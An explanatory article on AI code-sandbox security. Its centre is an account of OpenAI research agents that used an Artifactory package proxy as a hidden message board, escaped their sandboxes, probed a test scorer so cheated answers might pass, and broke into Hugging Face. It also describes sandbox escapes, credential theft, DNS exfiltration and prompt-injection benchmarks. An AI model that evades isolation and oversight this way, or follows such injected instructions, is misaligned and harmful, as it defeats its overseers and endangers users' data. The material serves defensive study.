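The provider can install a set of packages before the sandbox starts, as Anthropic does for the Claude API. This is the safest method, because nothing enters or leaves the sandbox while the program runs. But users get only the packages and versions that the provider chose.

Users can also download a package on their own computers and upload it like any other file. The sandbox still sends nothing out. The drawback is that one package often needs several others, and the user has to find them all.

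A package proxy is a server inside the provider's network that fetches packages from the public registries and keeps copies. The sandbox may contact the proxy but nothing else. A program in the sandbox can still put a little data in a request by asking for a package with a made-up name, and the proxy may pass that name on to the registry. This is harder to exploit than a name lookup, because an attacker can't normally read the registry's records of requests.

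Finally, the sandbox can contact the registries itself. E2B and Vercel allow this by default, and Claude's chat sandbox can reach PyPI and npm through its allowlist. Anyone with an account can publish packages to a registry, so a filter that allows access to a whole registry may let a program publish the salaries there.

| Method | What comes in while the sandbox runs | What goes out |
|---|---|---|
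| Preinstalled set | Nothing | Nothing |
| Upload by the user | Package files the user chose | Nothing |
| Package proxy | Packages from public registries, through the provider's server | Package names and versions, and anything else the proxy accepts |
| Direct access | Packages straight from the registries | Requests to another organisation's servers, and possibly uploads |

### ChatGPT gained package installs and lost them again

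ChatGPT's code interpreter started in 2023 with a preinstalled set of packages and no network access. In April 2023, Willison found that it would also install packages that users uploaded, and that these lasted for the rest of the chat. One database tool required several uploads, even though some of the packages it needed were already installed. Willison then uploaded whole programs, including one that runs JavaScript, a language ChatGPT wasn't supposed to be able to run. ChatGPT often responded that it couldn't run such files, but ran them when pressed.

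By January 2026 ChatGPT could install packages by itself, even on a free account. When Willison asked it to install something fun from npm, it added 41 packages in two seconds and drew a cow in text characters. The sandbox's network mode was labelled "caas_packages_only". Its settings sent every package request to an internal OpenAI server, with a username and password already filled in. Other outgoing requests failed. The names of the settings indicated that the server ran Artifactory, a package proxy made by JFrog.

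The installs stopped working in July. A user reported in *Package installation broken in ChatGPT containers* that the server answered every request with a "temporarily unavailable" error. Another user got the same error on 24 and 25 July and later a "not found" error, according to *ChatGPT container internal npm registry changed from HTTP 503 to HTTP 404* (2026). The change suggests that OpenAI had removed something and that the server wasn't just overloaded. On 30 August Willison found that ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode still blocked installs. People who need an extra package there can try uploading it, as users did in 2023. Paying subscribers can instead use ChatGPT Work, which has internet access.

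OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained the loss, but the timing suggests a reason. A few days before those tests, OpenAI had begun removing Artifactory from its research sandboxes after its own models broke out through it.

### Bad packages and vulnerable proxies

A malicious package runs inside the sandbox with the same rights as the model's code, so it can read the salaries and falsify the chart. But providers already assume that code in the sandbox may be hostile, and a malicious package gains little that the model's code didn't already have. If the network is closed, the package can spoil the answer but can't send the salaries to anyone. A proxy delivers whatever is in the registry, so it makes packages safer only if the provider also checks them.

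The proxy creates a separate risk, which doesn't depend on anyone publishing a bad package. It connects to both the sandbox and the internet, so code that takes over the proxy can reach the internet.

A proxy also exposes a lot of code to attack. Artifactory has to handle the package formats of many programming languages, whereas Firecracker, AWS's microVM software, is deliberately small. The settings Willison found in ChatGPT's sandbox included addresses for Rust and Docker packages, although neither Rust nor Docker was installed. Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that Artifactory's July release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws. JFrog has since listed another critical flaw, which could let someone bypass the login and gain administrator access.

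### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI trains and tests models in research sandboxes. Before the incident, it supplied packages to these sandboxes through Artifactory, partly to reduce outside contact and partly for reliability, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. Some could also reach web pages through a controlled cache. The sandboxes used for the hacking tests had no direct internet access, and in July OpenAI (2026) called their environment "highly isolated".

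The trouble started on 8 May, when an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It attacked Artifactory to try to get to the internet. The attack failed, but the agent left a file on the server. On 12 May another agent, which was missing a file, left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board.

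The agents could do this without breaking into anything, because the shared Artifactory credential that OpenAI had given them to install packages also let them save files. But by 26 May agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop this before July's break-out. In late May an internal team saw both an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software, and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The day before, agents had used the shared credential to gain administrator rights over Artifactory.

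On 4 July the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed. Staff investigated the next day and found that the agents had taken control of the server. The staff took it offline, removed the shared credential from new jobs and built a replacement. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of this response didn't know about the message board, which other staff had noticed twice. They focused on repairing the server but should have asked why so many agents were attacking it.

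### From the proxy to Hugging Face

On 8 July, agents reached the public internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the rebuilt Artifactory. On 9 July, OpenAI's firewall blocked an agent that tried to connect directly, so the firewall was not the weak point.

Agents then found access credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, including 14 that allowed changes to the users' accounts. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the production machines that process datasets, download four private code repositories and collect credentials for other internal systems. They also used exposed credentials to get into accounts on several other services.

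In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board in this period, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so the exact numbers are less certain than the general picture.

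OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. But the agents expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for cheating, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

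### Who noticed what?

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion, using a system in which language models sort through security alerts. It closed the holes and announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose model was responsible.

OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected any OpenAI data (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

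By 19 July agents had turned to OpenAI's own research systems, and their activity there led one of the company's monitoring tools to flag unusual use of Artifactory's credentials. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. It contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have them cancelled and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

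In that announcement OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This is true of the alert on 19 July, which came eleven days after the agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server. OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face, though readers could easily conclude that it had. It learned of the breach about a week afterwards, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

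### A shared store connects the sandboxes

OpenAI meant to keep the agents in these tests apart. Each had its own sandbox, and none had a tool for contacting the others. But all of them could read from and write to Artifactory, so they could exchange messages without any sandbox malfunctioning. In Lampson's terms, Artifactory was a storage channel.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) attributes the agents' shared memory to an upload credential left behind on the server. This fits the message board of May and June but not the July one, which agents set up after OpenAI had removed the shared credential. They created folders on the server and put their messages in the folder names. Wijk and colleagues found that this took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. They add that, as they understand it, JFrog didn't design Artifactory to hide its users' activity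 from one another.

A package proxy is hard to make truly read-only, because when a program requests a package the proxy doesn't hold, the proxy fetches it and saves a copy. If a program in another sandbox can detect that copy, it has received one bit of information. Wijk and colleagues report that agents in OpenAI's July tests noticed one another in much this way, by seeing which packages others were fetching.

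In a service with many customers, a shared store could let data out of a sandbox even though its network is closed. Hidden instructions in the payroll spreadsheet could make the model save the salaries in the store. An attacker with an ordinary account at the same service could then read the salaries from another sandbox. Willison's tests didn't establish whether ChatGPT's package server would have accepted files, and OpenAI's incident involved only its own research sandboxes.

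A shared store can also pass on bad software, so a user who chooses packages carefully might still get a malicious one that was added from someone else's sandbox. Starting on 9 July, an agent at OpenAI replaced a trusted item in Artifactory's store with its own version. Other sandboxes that requested the original could have received and run the replacement, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. AVID (2026), a database of flaws affecting AI systems, lists an earlier Artifactory flaw, from 2024, that could have allowed a similar substitution.

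The store also kept files after the agents that left them had finished. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found a stolen key and some code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator rights. Starting each job in a fresh sandbox gives little protection if files from earlier jobs remain on the package server.

Providers could avoid much of this by giving each customer a separate store. They could also fill the store in advance and take it offline, so that code that took over the server still couldn't reach the internet. Users would then have to wait for any package the provider hadn't copied, but they would have far more choice than with a preinstalled set.

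### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off the research sandboxes' access to Artifactory, which it later removed from the sandboxes completely. It moved every job in that environment into a microVM and at first blocked all outgoing traffic. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the internal model that had done most of the damage. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company also paused some of its training for that long.

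OpenAI's longer-term plan addresses the proxy problem by barring high-risk jobs from reaching the internet even indirectly, except for a cached service that some of them need. Two independent sets of network controls surround each sandbox, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing any shared service that the sandboxes can still contact. It is also developing tools that use its own models to test these boundaries regularly, which should help catch protections that later changes have undone.

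OpenAI now has AI monitors read the models' reasoning during training and testing as well. Severe alerts go at any hour to staff, who are expected to pause the job unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the monitors might do less well on an unfamiliar incident, because OpenAI studied this one closely while improving its monitoring. In June, an alarm did go off, and staff let the test continue even though they understood much of what was happening, so the new rule about pausing may matter more than the new monitors.

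JFrog concludes instead that security now depends mainly on how fast companies fix flaws. It notes that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. But OpenAI brought its rebuilt server online early on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet through another flaw just after midnight on 8 July. Fast repairs help against known flaws, but here they did not protect against the one the agents found next.

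### How much does this say about ordinary code sandboxes?

These conditions were very different from ordinary use, such as a chat assistant drawing a chart. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The model that led the attack was an internal prototype trained to be persistent, and some agents could reason for much longer than OpenAI's products allow. JFrog put the total computing time for the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU hours.

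Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products. Outside parties, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped it investigate, but Wijk and colleagues did not assess how far the break-in went.

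These differences make a model much less likely to attack a proxy during ordinary use, but they don't make the proxy more secure. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part in the attack on Hugging Face, though with its safeguards reduced. The first attempt to get out through Artifactory that OpenAI describes came from an agent that was filling in a spreadsheet and couldn't open a link, a situation any office worker's assistant could face.

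A person could also have attacked the proxy. ChatGPT's package server apparently ran the same software as the research one, and anyone with a free account could run code that contacted it. OpenAI hasn't said whether that server had the same flaws. If it did, an attacker who knew about them could have exploited them by giving the model code to run, even if the model wasn't misbehaving.

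## Has code broken out of the machine itself, and what could it reach from inside?

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a package server that their sandboxes could contact. Another way out would be to break through the sandbox itself and take over the host, the computer it runs on. Researchers have published several reports of hacking the code tools of Google, Microsoft and AWS, but only one of the main reports describes code taking control of the host.

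The table lists what the code gained, from least to most severe.

| What the code gained | Is it an escape? | Main report on a hosted tool |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox's own files | No | Google Gemini, 2025 |
| Administrator rights inside the sandbox | No | Microsoft Copilot, 2025 |
| Credentials that also work elsewhere | Not by itself | AWS AgentCore, 2025 |
| Access to another customer's sandbox | Yes | None of these reports |
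| Control of the host | Yes | Microsoft Copilot, 2026 |

The first two, reading all the system files and becoming administrator, are not escapes from the sandbox, though either would be a serious breach on an ordinary server. A sandbox provider has to treat the code as hostile, so it should expect the code to read every file there and perhaps become administrator. This does little harm if the sandbox holds nothing confidential except the user's own files, and if the administrator's powers end at the sandbox's boundary.

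### Google's files in the Gemini sandbox

At a Google hacking event in Las Vegas in 2024, Roni Carta and Justin Gardner got early access to a version of Gemini with a Python sandbox built on gVisor. The interface let them replace Gemini's code with their own. *We hacked Google’s A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (Carta, 2025) describes how they listed the sandbox's files and found a 579 MB program. Every outgoing connection they tried failed, including name lookups, so they copied the program out by printing it in pieces and reassembling it on their own computer.

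The program contained Google source code, including some that connects Gemini to services such as Google Flights. Google's security team had approved this code for release before launch. The program also contained internal files that Google hadn't meant to include, which define how it classifies user data and structures login credentials. An automated build step had added these files, although the program didn't need them. They contained no user data.

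Google lost some secrets, but the sandbox worked as it should. The network stayed closed, and the output went only to the people who had run the code, which Lampson's definition allows. Checking what goes into a sandbox before customers use it would prevent this kind of leak.

Google offered a $100,000 reward for breaking out of gVisor, but Carta and Gardner didn't try. Carta wrote that, as far as they had seen, nobody had managed it.

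### Copilot: from administrator to host

Microsoft added a Python sandbox to its Copilot assistant for businesses in April 2025. *How we Rooted Copilot* (Bernard, 2025) describes a flaw that the security company Eye Security found in it that month. A maintenance script with administrator rights ran a helper program from a folder that ordinary code could change, so the researchers could substitute their own program and gain the same rights.

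Bernard said they gained "absolutely nothing" from this. They found no interesting files, the sandbox allowed no outgoing traffic, and Microsoft had patched every known way out of the container. In July, Microsoft told them it had fixed the flaw and rated it as moderate, which was too low for a reward.

But administrator rights can help an attacker find the next weakness. In February 2026 Ori Lahav, a researcher at the security company Rubrik, reported a full escape from the same product. According to Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026), the escape began with another careless permission, which let ordinary code edit the script that started the sandbox as administrator.

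The sandbox had no internet access or working name lookups, and Lahav couldn't reach other Copilot sessions, so the new administrator rights also seemed nearly useless. But they let Lahav watch the sandbox's network traffic, which revealed that it was an Azure dynamic session. Anyone can rent one from Microsoft, so Lahav could study an identical sandbox without having to persuade Copilot to run each test.

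Lahav found a way out through a service on the host that helps containers start quickly. It accepted requests from inside the sandbox without requiring a login, and it wrote settings files to the host's disk as administrator. Because it didn't properly check the names it received, Lahav could make it write to other places on the disk and, eventually, run commands on the host.

The host had the internet access that the sandbox lacked, because the host has to download software and communicate with the rest of Azure. Lahav used this connection to send out documents that users would upload to the sandbox, and later realised that it could also carry instructions in. An attacker could send prompts to the victim's Copilot and read its answers. Copilot can read the victim's email, files and calendar. A Word document with hidden instructions was enough to start the attack. Microsoft had fixed the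 flaw before Lahav recorded the final demonstration, so Lahav simulated the connection to the attacker, but the rest was real.

If this had happened to the payroll office, the attacker could then have asked Copilot for anything else the payroll worker could open.

Lahav couldn't reach any other customer's sandbox from the host, because the host was itself a virtual machine and Lahav's sandbox was the only customer workload on it. Microsoft deserves credit for this second boundary, which kept a bad flaw from being much worse.

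Microsoft fixed the administrator flaw on 19 March and the escape in mid-April. It paid Lahav $48,000 for the escape, which has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The faulty service also ran on two of Microsoft's general cloud products, Azure Container Apps and Azure Kubernetes Service, so the flaw threatened more than Copilot.

### Credentials that AWS puts within reach

AWS customers give a program access to other AWS services by assigning it a role, which is a named set of permissions. If a developer attaches a role to an AgentCore code interpreter, code in the sandbox can get temporary credentials for that role from the metadata service, a server reachable from inside the microVM. This lets the code fetch a spreadsheet from S3 storage, for example, without anyone entering a password.

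Any code in the sandbox can request these credentials, and they also work outside it. Sonrai Security took a set from an interpreter in Sandbox mode, copied them to its own computer and used them to contact an AWS identity service that the sandbox couldn't reach. The closed network limited what code inside the sandbox could do with the role, but it didn't reduce the role's permissions.

An employee who is allowed to run code in the interpreter but not to open the salary files could print the credentials as ordinary output and use them to open the files. An outside attacker who relies on hidden instructions needs another way to get the credentials out, and until April 2026 could use name lookups. The theft would be hard to trace, because AWS's logs attribute anything done with the credentials to the interpreter and, by default, don't record who ran code in it.

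AWS filtered out code that mentioned the metadata service's address, but Sonrai easily got past the filter. AWS replied that access to the service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for giving the interpreter a suitable role. It also published a page explaining the risk.

AWS had a point, since code needs credentials to use S3 and only the customer knows which files it should see. But AWS's own starter toolkit for setting up agents created a role with far too much access. The role could read all the S3 storage in the customer's account, use every DynamoDB database and read every password and key in Secrets Manager, according to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026). The same role can be used for an agent or a code interpreter, and BeyondTrust found that some published examples of code interpreters used it.

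So if the payroll office's chart tool had this role, instructions hidden in one spreadsheet could reach all the files and passwords the company stored in those services.

In a second article on AgentCore, Unit 42 found that an agent with the toolkit's default role could also read other agents' memories, download their software and run code in any code interpreter in the account. Running code in another interpreter lets an agent with few permissions use that interpreter's broader ones. AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. A narrower default role would be safer, because developers often keep the settings that worked in their first test.

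On 14 February 2026 AWS changed the metadata service. The older version gives out credentials in response to a simple web request. The newer one requires the program to get a session token first, using a different type of request. This protects agents whose software has a common flaw that lets an outsider choose which address it fetches, because the outsider usually can't make the software send both requests.

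According to Unit 42, customers who hadn't used these AgentCore services before that date now get only the newer version. Existing customers get only the newer version for new agents, but their code interpreters apparently still accept both versions.

The change makes little difference to a code interpreter, because code already inside can carry out both steps. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* demonstrates this and recommends a simpler protection, which is to run the interpreter without a role. The role is optional, and without one there are no credentials to steal. A tool that only draws charts from uploaded files, for example, doesn't need one.

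When an agent needs data from AWS, Sonrai suggests handling access through a separate function outside the sandbox that can perform only a few fixed operations. The agent could then request last month's salary table, for example, without holding credentials that also give access to everything else. This takes more work than attaching a role, but it leaves much less for an attacker to steal.

### A closed sandbox with an open mailbox

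Closing the network restricts where code can send data, but code may still be able to read or change a great deal through the connections that remain. For example, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that works with a user's email, files and chats, had a sandbox that was supposed to block network access. Code inside it could still call the same tools as the agent, including those that read the user's Outlook email and SharePoint files. (Copilot Cowork is a different product from Anthropic's Claude Cowork.)

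PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes how an attacker could use this access. The test user added a skill (a package of instructions and scripts) from the internet to compare two documents. One of the skill's scripts compared the documents and also started taking commands from an attacker's server.

The script communicated with that server through a service outside the sandbox that copied files in and out. The service fetched any web address the script gave it, so the script could download commands and send back results by adding them to an address. Pressing Copilot Cowork's stop button didn't end the attack, because background programs kept running.

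The attacker's code never left the sandbox, so this was a leak rather than an escape, but the attacker could read far more than the two documents. PromptArmor reported it on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the problem. PromptArmor doesn't say whether Microsoft also reduced what code in the sandbox can read, and if it didn't, another leak would expose just as much.

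Google seems to have handled this better in Gemini. Some of Gemini's sandboxes could use Google services such as Flights. Carta and Gardner occasionally got their own code to run in what appeared to be one of these sandboxes. They had hoped to reach a function that might read files from Google's internal systems, but Google's security team found that the sandbox couldn't call it. Google treats code in the sandbox as untrusted and checks each service request outside the sandbox, where the code can't alter the check.

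### Claude Cowork on the Mac

In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI reported an escape from Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which at the time ran its code in a virtual machine on the user's own Mac rather than in a hosted sandbox. The Mac held no other customers' data, but it did hold the user's own files, which the virtual machine was meant to protect.

The researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message. The agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac without asking permission, as Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI told The Hacker News.

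The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes two weaknesses that made the escape possible. The Mac let the virtual machine read and change the Mac's files, though only the virtual machine's administrator was supposed to have this access. A flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel then let ordinary code become administrator. Together, these weaknesses gave the agent access to everything the logged-in user could reach.

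Administrator rights inside the sandbox were useless to Bernard, but in Cowork they gave access to the whole home folder, because Cowork relied on the virtual machine's own kernel to keep code away from the share. Anthropic had written in May that the virtual machine in Cowork's first version had access to the user's chosen folder and a Claude settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". Either the later version shared more than the first, or the description was true only for code without administrator rights.

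Anthropic keeps Cowork's own credentials in the Mac's keychain, outside the virtual machine, but programmers often keep other keys in ordinary files. The researchers listed cloud credentials and SSH keys, which give access to other computers, among the data an attacker could take.

Anthropic now runs Cowork in the cloud by default, which Fadilpašić (2026) calls a partial mitigation in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*. Code that broke out of the cloud version would not land on the user's own Mac. People who ran Cowork locally were still exposed in late July, according to SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*. Linux's developers had fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June, but Cowork's users benefit only when Anthropic puts the corrected kernel into its virtual machine.

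Accomplish AI estimated that about half a million Mac users had been vulnerable before Anthropic's update, Techzine reported. The estimate covers people who used Cowork locally and isn't evidence that anyone attacked them.

Removing the broad share would be a better fix than only patching the kernel, because Linux will have other flaws of this kind, and each could reopen the same path if the share were still there.

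### Did the isolation layers hold?

Anthropic concluded that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself" after its own network proxy failed while its standard isolation software kept working, including seccomp, a Linux filter on system calls.

The cases at other companies mostly support this. In Copilot, the faults were in the startup scripts and in a service that Microsoft added to the host. BeyondTrust got data out of AWS's code interpreter through DNS lookups, but it praised the isolation that Firecracker provides.

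Anthropic made another such mistake in Cowork. Before starting the virtual machine, its software checked that the disk image (the file containing the machine's operating system) was present and had a version label, but not whether anyone had altered it. A malicious program already running on the Mac could therefore change the image and keep control of the virtual machine across restarts, according to *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

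The Mac escape fits the rule less well. The Linux kernel has survived far more attacks than anything Anthropic has built, yet it still had a flaw that let code gain administrator access. But the flaw would have done much less damage without the shared file system, which was part of Anthropic's design. The software that kept the virtual machine separate from the Mac doesn't seem to have failed.

These cases are weaker evidence that the isolation layers hold than they seem, because most of the researchers never attacked those layers. Carta and Gardner decided that breaking gVisor was a different kind of challenge, and the AWS researchers didn't need to break Firecracker because they could get out through name lookups. Attackers normally take the easiest way out, so as providers close the easier routes, more people will probably test the layers underneath. Models have also tried to get past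 sandbox network limits themselves, including an internal OpenAI model described by Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* in November.

Firecracker has had serious flaws of its own. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), a security notice from January, describes a flaw in the "jailer", a companion program that restricts Firecracker on the host in case code breaks out of the microVM. The flaw could let someone overwrite files on the host. It is less urgent than a flaw in the microVM itself, but it matters if code does break out.

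The other flaw was in Firecracker itself. An administrator inside the microVM could crash the Firecracker process and might be able to run code on the host, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), published in April. Running code on the host would be a full escape, so providers have another reason to fix flaws that give code administrator rights, even when those rights seem useless.

The April flaw was harder to exploit than that description suggests. It affected only an optional method of connecting the microVM's devices that is off by default, and running code on the host required further conditions, such as a custom kernel. AWS released corrected versions, said none of its own services was affected, and credited Anthropic with reporting the flaw.

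Customers of E2B and Vercel, which also rely on Firecracker, usually can't see which version or options those companies use. A customer with confidential data could reasonably ask whether the provider turned on the optional component and how soon it installed the April fix.

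## If the sandbox leaks, will the model refuse to leak?

Customers usually can't inspect a provider's sandbox, and several providers have misjudged their own. The model itself is a second line of defence, because in the payroll example it has to write the program that sends the salaries away. It could ignore the hidden instruction, or refuse and warn the user.

A model's refusal can protect against openings nobody has found yet, which network rules can't do. Refusals also make attackers work harder, as Claude's did for a while in Johann Rehberger's upload attack.

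### Unlikely is different from impossible

A closed network blocks the program on every attempt, regardless of what the spreadsheet contains, whereas a model that refuses an instruction once may follow it the next time or after a small change in wording.

If each attack attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, that chance is about 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000.

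Sandbox boundaries fail too, as the name lookups showed. An opening lets data out every time until engineers close it, but they can then test that it stays closed. Developers can train a model against attacks they know about, but they can't list every wording that might work.

Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a separate model checks each command before it runs. According to Anthropic, it catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user asked for, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. About one overeager action in six still gets through, so Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox rather than in place of one.

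### CIRCLE: requests that use up the machine

*Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, July 2025) tested seven OpenAI and Google models with the companies' hosted code interpreters. It used 1,260 prompts for tasks that would use a lot of processor time, memory or disk space. Sixty asked for this openly. The other 1,200 paired each of 60 different tasks with 20 innocent-sounding explanations, such as a team wanting to tune its servers.

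The interpreters ran whatever code the models wrote. GPT-4.1, also one of the models tested, then sorted each result into one of six categories: a refusal, a safer alternative, a question to the user, inadequate code, a completed task or a timeout.

Refusals were rare, ranging from 0.5% for GPT-4.1 to 7.1% for o4-mini, but o4-mini also completed the most tasks, at 70.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 19.8%, largely because 65.1% of its runs timed out. Google stopped code after 30 seconds, so in many of these runs the sandbox probably prevented what the model was willing to do. Chua treats a timeout as a sign of possible danger, but it can equally mean that the provider's limit worked. The paper also gives its own time limit as five minutes in one place and three in another, which makes the timeouts harder to interpret.

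These results don't show that the models would help steal data. CIRCLE has no data-theft tasks, and Chua deliberately kept its tasks within the limits of an ordinary interpreter. A developer might have a good reason to ask for a program that fills a gigabyte of memory, and refusing would often be wrong.

Chua offers thin evidence for the conclusion that innocent-sounding explanations substantially weaken the models' defences. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused some disguised requests but none of the 60 open ones. The disguised requests also contained different tasks, so comparing them with the open ones can't isolate the effect of the disguise.

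### CIBER: four ways to attack an agent

In *CIBER* (February 2026), Ba, Li and Li tested more harmful actions, including reading sensitive files and deleting data. They ran 57,000 tests on two open-source agents. OpenInterpreter gives the model direct, unfiltered access to the computer's command line, while OpenCodeInterpreter scans code for forbidden operations and runs it in a sandbox.

Ba and colleagues tested OpenInterpreter with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, and OpenCodeInterpreter with three small models trained for it. They also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on OpenCodeInterpreter to separate the effect of the agent's design from the model's.

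| Attack | What the attacker controls | Average success with plain-language instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | The conversation history, which shows the agent obeying similar requests and earning praise | 73.3% |
| Indirect prompt injection | The code about to run, or the output the model reads | 71.8% |
| Direct prompt injection | The user's message | 59.4% |
| Backdoor | The agent's standing instructions, which now contain a trigger | 20.3% |

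Ba and colleagues judged whether an attack had succeeded by checking the container for effects such as an altered file or a new process. They counted a success even if the agent had said it was refusing. If the agent agreed but the action failed, they recorded only an attempt. This is sensible, since an agent can apologise and run the code anyway.

The attacks' average success rate ranged from 48.0% against GPT-5-mini, which refused 22.5% of the time, to 69.3% against GPT-4o. Using the sandboxed agent lowered the success rate in some cases. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, memory poisoning succeeded in 87.1% of tests on OpenInterpreter and 66.9% on OpenCodeInterpreter.

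The most worrying result for leaks is that the agents usually complied with requests to read sensitive files, although they were fairly good at resisting openly destructive requests, such as deleting files. This makes sense because a program that reads the salary table looks much the same whether the result goes into a chart or to an attacker. Requests also succeeded more often when they described a program step by step in English (62.5%) than when they supplied finished code (48.4%).

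There are reasons to be cautious about the high percentages. In the indirect injection tests on OpenCodeInterpreter, the attacker's code replaced the model's code just before it ran, so the model couldn't refuse. Some of the 25 scenarios also involve actions that a code sandbox should allow, such as listing the files in a folder. And an outsider who has edited a payroll spreadsheet can't normally rewrite the conversation history or the agent's standing instructions.

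The low success rate for backdoors, by contrast, understates the risk. The small models rarely responded to the trigger, while GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same agent responded 65.9% of the time. A model can look safe in a test like this because it isn't capable enough to follow the attacker's instructions.

CIBER leaves out subtle side-channel leaks and doesn't test the hosted interpreters or any of the strongest models of late 2026. It gives good reasons not to rely on a model to refuse, but its percentages don't predict how often a current product would fail.

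### When the user delivers the attack

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The prompt arrived in an email that looked like an ordinary request for help. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's AWS credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of them.

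Anthropic says its model defences depend on what the user wants. In this case the user had supplied the instructions, so there was no conflict for a filter to detect. Anthropic also says a human contractor would have done the same with this script. That seems a little generous to the model. Many contractors probably would have, but a careful one might have asked why a setup task required sending passwords to a stranger.

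Anthropic proposes fixing this in the environment, with network rules that block the upload whatever the reason for it and file restrictions that keep the credentials out of reach. The exercise took place on an employee's computer, not in a hosted sandbox, but the same trick could work on the payroll office. A worker there might paste in a colleague's prompt for producing the monthly chart without noticing a step that sends the table elsewhere. A sandbox with no way to send data out would stop that step even if both the worker and the model missed it.

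After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. Staff then added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Why the published rates are so much lower

In the same article, Anthropic reports that prompt injections in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts. The rate rose to 5% to 6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures. The figures appeared in May 2026, three months after the exercise in which Claude failed 24 times out of 25.

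The two results are compatible because the user asked for the action in the exercise, whereas in a typical prompt injection the instruction comes from a document or web page, and the model can notice that the user never asked for it.

The averages also cover many attacks, most of which fail, whereas Anthropic repeated a single prompt that had already worked. The 24 successes show that this one prompt was reliable, which is enough for an attacker, but they don't show that Claude would obey 96% of malicious requests from users.

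Earlier results suggest that weaknesses are concentrated in particular situations. In November 2025 figures reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had had the same independent 4.7% chance, the success rate within 100 attempts would have been about 99%. The actual rate was lower probably because some targets resisted almost every attack while others were easy to exploit.

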